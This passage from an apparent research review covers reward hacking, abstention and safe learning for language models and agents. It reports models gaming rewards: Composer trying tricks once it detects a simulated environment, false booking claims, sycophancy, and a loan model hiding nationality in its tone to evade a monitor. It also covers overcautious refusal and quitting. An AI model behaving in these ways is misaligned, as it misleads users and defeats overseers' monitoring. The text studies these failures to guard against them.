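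A better remedy is to treat the outcomes as fixed when updating the forecast. In the bank example, a forecast of 100% produces runs 80% of the time, so the next forecast is 80%. That forecast produces runs 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% produces them 65% of the time, and the forecasts approach 60%. Supervised training on logged outcomes works roughly like this. A policy gradient on live outcomes doesn't, because it reinforces any forecast that scored well, including one that scored well by influencing the event. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem in *Future-as-Label* by training on events that had already happened.

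Oesterheld and colleagues studied ideal forecasters using mathematics and simulations, so their results don't show that a language model has learned to steer events this way. The risk is probably greatest when an agent forecasts its own success, because it controls the result almost completely. It could state a 0% chance of finishing a task and then deliberately fail. To prevent this, its reward would need an extra term for success, like the term for right answers in RLCR's reward.

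### How soon real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can target any part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when a model cheats, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

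A programmer can see when a broken tool call has left a task undone, and Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Simulations also have weaknesses. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that when Composer detects a simulated environment, it tries tricks to get a better reward.

But Cursor's second example doesn't support the argument very well. Jackson and colleagues noticed the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, not from user complaints. Each question may have seemed reasonable to the person who received it. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

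Users can expose cheating only if they notice it, mind it, and report it in time. The customer with the false booking notices only after the rating has entered the training data. The person who wants validation doesn't mind, so measured satisfaction goes up. If 2% of users get harmful encouragement and like it, a live trial would record a small improvement in satisfaction.

Some users may also be dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback, from people who could only rate a model's outputs, was enough to spread false information to other users. Real users are a good check on immediate, visible failures, such as code that doesn't run, but a poor check on needless abstention, because they never see the answer the model withheld.

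### Scoring the cases that used to be dropped

Cursor's first fix was to score examples it had previously discarded. Other developers have tested whether to score or discard such examples under more controlled conditions, using mathematics and programming problems. Their models reason at length before answering, and training cuts off any response that reaches a length limit. A response that is cut off has no answer to grade, so the developer must either discard it or count it as wrong.

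The developers behind the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tried both with a 7-billion-parameter model. When they dropped unfinished responses from the calculation altogether, accuracy on finished ones rose. But the model ran into the limit more and more often, and its overall accuracy fell. They describe this as apparently a form of reward hacking. The relationship is

overall accuracy = share finished × accuracy when finished.

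Dropping the unfinished responses rewards only accuracy on the finished ones. If a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, its overall accuracy is 30%. If it then finishes 40% and gets 60% of those right, its graded accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but its overall accuracy falls to 24%. In the terms used for abstention, both selective risk and coverage have fallen.

When the developers counted unfinished responses as wrong, overall accuracy rose and the model wrote more concisely. They had worried that this would penalise sound reasoning for being long, but all versions of the model were equally accurate when tested with a length limit four times as long.

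Other results are more mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that penalising unfinished responses added a lot of noise when the token limit was low, but improved results in the final stage, when the limit was about 32,000 tokens. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the best final results for a programming model by dropping only a random portion of the unfinished responses and keeping all those that had started repeating themselves. Dropping every unfinished response made performance rise quickly and then fall sharply.

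The difference seems to be how much control the model has over whether a case gets dropped. If a server crashes at random, the developer can safely discard the affected tasks, since scoring them would only add noise. But if the model can cause the crash, discarding them lets it avoid a low score by crashing the server. The same problem could affect a chatbot whose developer trains only on conversations where the user gave feedback. Training would then penalise an answer that provoked a complaint, but not a slightly worse one that made the user give up and leave.

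### Tracking abstention and auditing answers

The clearest warning sign in the Composer case was a falling rate of edits. An abstention rate is easy to monitor because nobody has to know whether the answers were right. A developer can track it separately for each kind of task and investigate any sudden rise or drop.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta tracked false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, over 15 versions of a social chatbot. The rate rose in some early versions and later fell, going from over 20% to under 5% on requests from users. But it measures only one kind of mistake, so a model that answered everything would score perfectly.

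Meta also learned to distrust rewards that rose too quickly. The reward model preferred replies from version 12 of the chatbot to those from the previous version 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live trial, a measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the user and internal results as a warning, and tries to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

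Neither check shows whether the model abstains on the right questions. It could keep its abstention rate at 20% while switching from declining hard questions to declining easy ones. To detect that, the developer needs cases with known answers, such as requests that need clarification, requests that don't, and tasks where the developer has made a tool fail.

In Zhang and colleagues' test with the Reddit posts, for example, training had made the Qwen models 6 to 25 percentage points more likely to endorse people at fault. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, the same models stayed within about 4 points of the original. The Reddit test revealed a larger change because the posts had known verdicts, which let the researchers separate unwarranted reassurance from ordinary warmth. They ran the same test on publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable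 ones endorsed people at fault more often than their original versions did, even when the person asked for honesty.

An audit also has to be large enough to include rare cases. If a model misleads 2% of users every time, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one case. If it misleads those users only a tenth of the time, the same sample has a 67% chance of including none, and the developer needs about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

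The auditor then has to recognise the case. For a false booking, the auditor only has to compare the reply with the tool's error message, which the developer can see even though the user can't. Subtle pressure is harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues asked several language models to identify replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best averaged 62% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

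These audits are most useful if the developer keeps their results out of the reward. If the model trains on the results, it may learn to behave well only on cases that look like an audit. Mixing the known cases into ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognise.

### Limiting how far ahead the reward reaches

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the incentive for one kind of cheating, in which an early action sets up a reward for a later one. Audits, by contrast, look for cheating after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, but MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only with its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the action will be later.

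In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the code passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with both rewards, for a total of 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step only with the reward for correctness, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests.

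The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the ordinary model. But that model's code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, and the model trained with MONA did better.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and it almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect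 the decisions.

MONA wouldn't have stopped most of the tricks described so far, because they take only one step. A model can avoid a penalty immediately by making a broken tool call, or get a good rating straight away by falsely claiming to have made a booking. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't address such cases, including sycophancy. It would help more with an agent that asks a question to steer the user towards an easier task. When the agent asked the question, an overseer could judge whether it was necessary, and the agent would get no credit for the easy success that followed.

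MONA conflicts with learning from consequences. The proposed fix for Composer's questions credits each question with the result of the later edit, and MONA removes that link. RLHS relies on the same link, using simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues argue against this kind of hindsight feedback for future, more capable systems because it lets a model be rewarded for plans that its overseers don't understand.

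The loan experiment also tested a compromise, in which a frozen copy of the model made the final decision and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The model learned to cheat again, this time by influencing the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. A person who acts on a chatbot's advice is in much the same position as the frozen copy, so scoring the advice by what happens next can reward the chatbot for pushing the person towards whatever scores well.

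An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies that its overseer can recognise as good in advance, so it may miss better ones. If the overseer wrongly believes that the model is reliable on some kind of question, bad outcomes won't correct the threshold until the overseer's estimates change. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first, except where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

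## Errors too costly to learn from

A model that learns from consequences has to make mistakes first, so learning this way makes sense only if later gains can make up for the losses. ExAUL's guarantee, for example, assumes a limit on the harm from any single error. But some errors are irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls these catastrophes and gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

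If a right answer earns 1 point and a catastrophe loses 1 million, then under the threshold rule the model should answer only when the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a million. The model would have to give about 3 million answers without a catastrophe to establish from experience, with 95% confidence, that the chance is that low. If the true rate is one in 100,000, those answers will cause about 30 catastrophes and lose about 30 million points, while the right answers earn about 3 million.

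Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying every kind of action. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that some agents designed to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything. Eventually, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause.

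Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so it can only guess, and it can't undo its choice. To do better, it needs something more, such as a safe way to decline or a person to ask.

### Abstaining with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can always abstain safely but cannot ask for help. For each input, it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means acting as its existing policy recommends. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The learner gets feedback only when it commits.

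The learner can still infer something about inputs it hasn't tried, because similar inputs have similar rewards. If two inputs are a distance *D* apart, their average rewards for committing differ by at most *LD*, where *L* is a fixed number. Liaw and Plaut also assume that committing on the most familiar input, which they place at distance 0, has a positive reward.

The first result is that the learner has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it tries anything. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, and an input has a 1/2 chance of being at distance 2, a 1/4 chance of being at distance 4, a 1/8 chance of being at distance 8, and so on. The average distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so a learner that always commits on its first input has infinite expected regret. So does one that commits with a fixed positive probability, because even 2% of an infinite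 loss is infinite. This rules out forcing answers to a random 2% of questions when the possible harm has no limit. Real harms have limits, but the average harm can still depend mostly on rare inputs that a trial of ordinary size would miss.

The second result is that caution doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose the learner will receive 1,000 inputs, all at distance 1,000, and *L* is 1. Committing either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time. The two cases are equally likely, and the learner can't tell which it is in without committing. A learner that ever commits has a 50% chance of losing 999 points on its first attempt, so its average regret is at least 499.5. A learner that never commits has a 50% chance of missing out on 1,000 points, so its average regret is 500. The same argument works for *T* inputs at distance *T*, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per input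 shrinks towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that the learner should always abstain in this situation. When *L* is 1, the averages alone don't support that conclusion, because they are almost equal for trying once and never trying. The case for abstaining is stronger if *L* is larger, or if causing a harm is worse than missing a benefit of the same size.

### Experimenting close to familiar inputs

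Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small bins and tracks the average reward for committing in each. When inputs differ in only one feature, it permanently stops committing in a bin once

average reward + margin for noise + *Lw* < 0,

where *w* is the width of the bin. Even a generous estimate of the reward is then negative. Until that point the algorithm keeps committing, so it is cautious about unfamiliar inputs but quite willing to make mistakes inside the trusted region.

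For example, an agent might pay invoices, with a reward for paying that depends only on the size of the invoice. Very small invoices are familiar, and paying one earns 1 point. The average reward can change by at most 0.1 points for every extra £1,000. Paying an invoice for £10,000 therefore can't lose points on average, while one for £30,000 could lose up to 2 and one for £1 million up to 99. If the developer will accept an average loss of 2 points on an invoice, the trusted region ends at £30,000.

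The agent then pays an invoice for £18,000. For simplicity, assume the result reveals the exact average reward for invoices of that size. The table shows what the agent could infer from a good result (+0.8) or a bad one (−0.5).

| Invoice | Before any result | After +0.8 at £18,000 | After −0.5 at £18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | At least 0.5: pay | At least 0.5: pay | At least 0.5: pay |
| £15,000 | Could be −0.5: try | At least 0.5: pay | At most −0.2: abstain |
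| £25,000 | Could be −1.5: try | At least 0.1: pay | Between −1.2 and 0.2: try |
| £40,000 | Could be −3: abstain | Could be −1.4: try | Could be −2.7: abstain |

One good result shows that paying any invoice up to £26,000 is worthwhile, and it raises the limit for safe experiments by the agent from £30,000 to £46,000. One bad result rules out invoices between £13,000 and £23,000.

The published algorithm learns less than this, because it applies each result only to the bin it came from and keeps the trusted region fixed. Liaw and Plaut suggest using results from nearby bins as a future improvement. Noise also slows learning. Suppose the bins are £1,000 wide, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the agent expects 10,000 invoices. In a bin with an average loss of 0.5, it would make about 470 payments before it stopped. If the invoices fall evenly across 30 bins, only about 330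 will arrive in each, so the agent will never stop making these mistakes, although the trusted region limits how bad each one can be.

Liaw and Plaut tested the cautious algorithm in simulations with up to 500,000 inputs. In the hardest setting, the reward was 1 minus the distance, and the inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often. With 500,000 inputs, the best possible policy would earn about 140,000 points, and committing on the most extreme input would usually lose more than that. A standard bandit algorithm that ignores distance did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. When extreme inputs were very rare, the standard algorithm also did well.

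For inputs with *n* features, the proven bound on expected regret after *T* inputs grows as

(*L* + σ²) × *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × P(distance ≥ ln *T*),

where σ² measures the noise and ln *T* is the radius of the trusted region. The second term counts the benefits the learner misses by abstaining outside the region. Without the logarithms, the first term would give a regret per input of about *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)), the same rate as in Cortes and colleagues' bound for flexible boundaries. Reducing that to 0.1 would take 1,000 inputs with one feature and a trillion with ten. With the logarithms, it takes hundreds of billions even with one feature.

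The trusted region grows with *T*, so a learner that expects more inputs takes larger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any error stops being catastrophic if *T* is large enough. The model is therefore poorly suited to errors that cause deaths, though it is reasonable for financial losses.

### Asking a mentor

If the learner can ask a person, it can abstain and still find out what it should have done. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor to show it which action to take. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. This is hard because small risks accumulate. If each action is 99.99% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 actions is 37%.

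They proved that no algorithm can achieve this in general. Suppose there are two possible actions and 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, and the right action in one kind reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds, and it will be wrong in about half of them. Even if a wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one over a million decisions, while the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

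The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. It learns which policies in the family best match the mentor's answers, and asks some questions at random to keep learning. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining mistakes mild. As the number of decisions grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

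In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when some actions have permanent effects. The agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell doesn't count as successful just because it earns as much as it can there. The number of questions grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) for *T* decisions and *n* features. The table ignores constants.

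| Features | Questions per million decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

The mentor needs to know what to do in each situation, but doesn't have to explain why or estimate the risk. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who approves drug doses without checking them will teach the agent to make the same mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

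Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers many possible models of the world and gives more weight to those that fit its experience, without needing a measure of distance. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It tends to ask its mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always asks when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

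Suppose nobody has yet caused a fatal overdose. One of the agent's models predicts that everything continues as normal unless there is a fatal overdose, after which all rewards will be zero. Until an overdose happens, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it and avoids the overdose. If the model's initial weight is *w*, the chance that the agent is the first to cause the overdose is at most (1 − β)/*w*. If *w* is 0.1%, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and limiting the chance to 1% requires a β of 99.999%.

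In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's agent does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking a question falls to zero. But they don't say how many questions this takes, and the calculations are impractical unless the models are very simple. The guarantee also applies to beneficial events, so a very pessimistic agent would avoid being the first to do something useful.

### Distance and reversibility for language models

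It is hard to define a distance between questions that reflects how dangerous a wrong answer would be. One person might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and another might ask the same thing but mention that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. The questions are worded almost identically, but "yes" is much more dangerous for the second person because the combination can cause serious bleeding. A better measure would place the questions far apart, but building it requires much of the medical knowledge that the model is supposed to learn. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 algorithm needs perfect distances, and compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

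The evidence on existing detectors of unfamiliar text is mixed. Many compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a simple measure of the angle between embeddings works very well, and that fine-tuning can improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for a task damages the geometry these methods rely on. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that many detectors were designed for models that sort inputs into fixed classes, and offers a method for language models. Even a good detector might miss the warfarin question, because questions about common medicines are familiar.

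Embeddings also have far too many features for Liaw and Plaut's bound to be useful. With 1,024 features, the number in one set that *Trust The Typical* examined, *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)) would still be above 0.97 after a trillion inputs. A developer could use a single confidence score instead, but then the reward would have to change gradually with the score. That requirement can fail badly, since some of GPT-5.4's wrong answers in ExAUL's tests had the highest possible score.

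For agents that use tools, it is often easier to tell whether an action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a system that sorts tool calls into five classes of reversibility and, by default, asks for approval before running calls in three of them. These labels don't measure how bad an error would be, but they can help a developer decide which actions an agent can safely try and learn from.

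### Substitutes for live mistakes

A developer can learn about a catastrophe from a near miss, without the full harm. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but not fatal food poisoning, though their model doesn't include this kind of learning. If one in 100 fraudulent payments gets past the bank's checks, an agent that attempts 200 a year will cause about two losses. The developer could learn from all 200 attempts if the reward counts a blocked payment as a failure. The false murder tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 was a near miss of this kind, because a spam filter caught it.

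An agent can make these mistakes itself in simulation, where they do no real harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ only slightly, but the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. It must get both right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents abstained too late. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it before discovering that there was no suitable replacement.

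In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated high-stakes scenarios, instructing them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. With this instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03, on scales from 0 to 3. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would quit harmless tasks, which is why the pairs in *AgentAbstain* are useful. Some agents also behave differently in simulation, as Cursor's Composer did.

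A developer can also run a model on real cases without using its output. For example, a dosing model could recommend a dose for every patient while a pharmacist decides the dose as usual. But comparing the two shows only whether the model and the pharmacist agree, and both could be wrong. The method is also weaker for agents, because when an agent chooses a different action from the one actually taken, the developer can't see what would have happened next. Even 3,000 cases without a serious error show only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

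Staged release limits how many people an unknown fault can affect. Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and a new version causes serious harm in one of every 10,000. Full release would cause about 100 harms a day, while release to 1% of users would cause about one, though an irreversible error would still be unacceptable for the person it happened to. Each stage has to last long enough for people to discover the harm. If that usually takes a month, a week at 1% will reveal very little. A developer can also stage the release by risk, starting with actions that are easy to undo, much as Liaw and Plaut's learner starts near familiar inputs.

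### The harm from abstaining

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always safe, but refusing to help can also cause irreparable harm. A person with chest pain who gets no useful answer may wait until morning instead of seeking treatment. With the stakes from the dose example, penalizing abstention by 60 points would lower the threshold for answering from 99% to 39%.

Excessive caution can also do harm even when no single refusal is serious. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In the quitting experiment, GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85, a drop ten times the average. Permanent abstention also hides any later improvement in the model.

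A model can abstain on one question and still help. If it can't diagnose someone's chest pain, it can still tell them to call an ambulance, which requires far less confidence than naming the cause.
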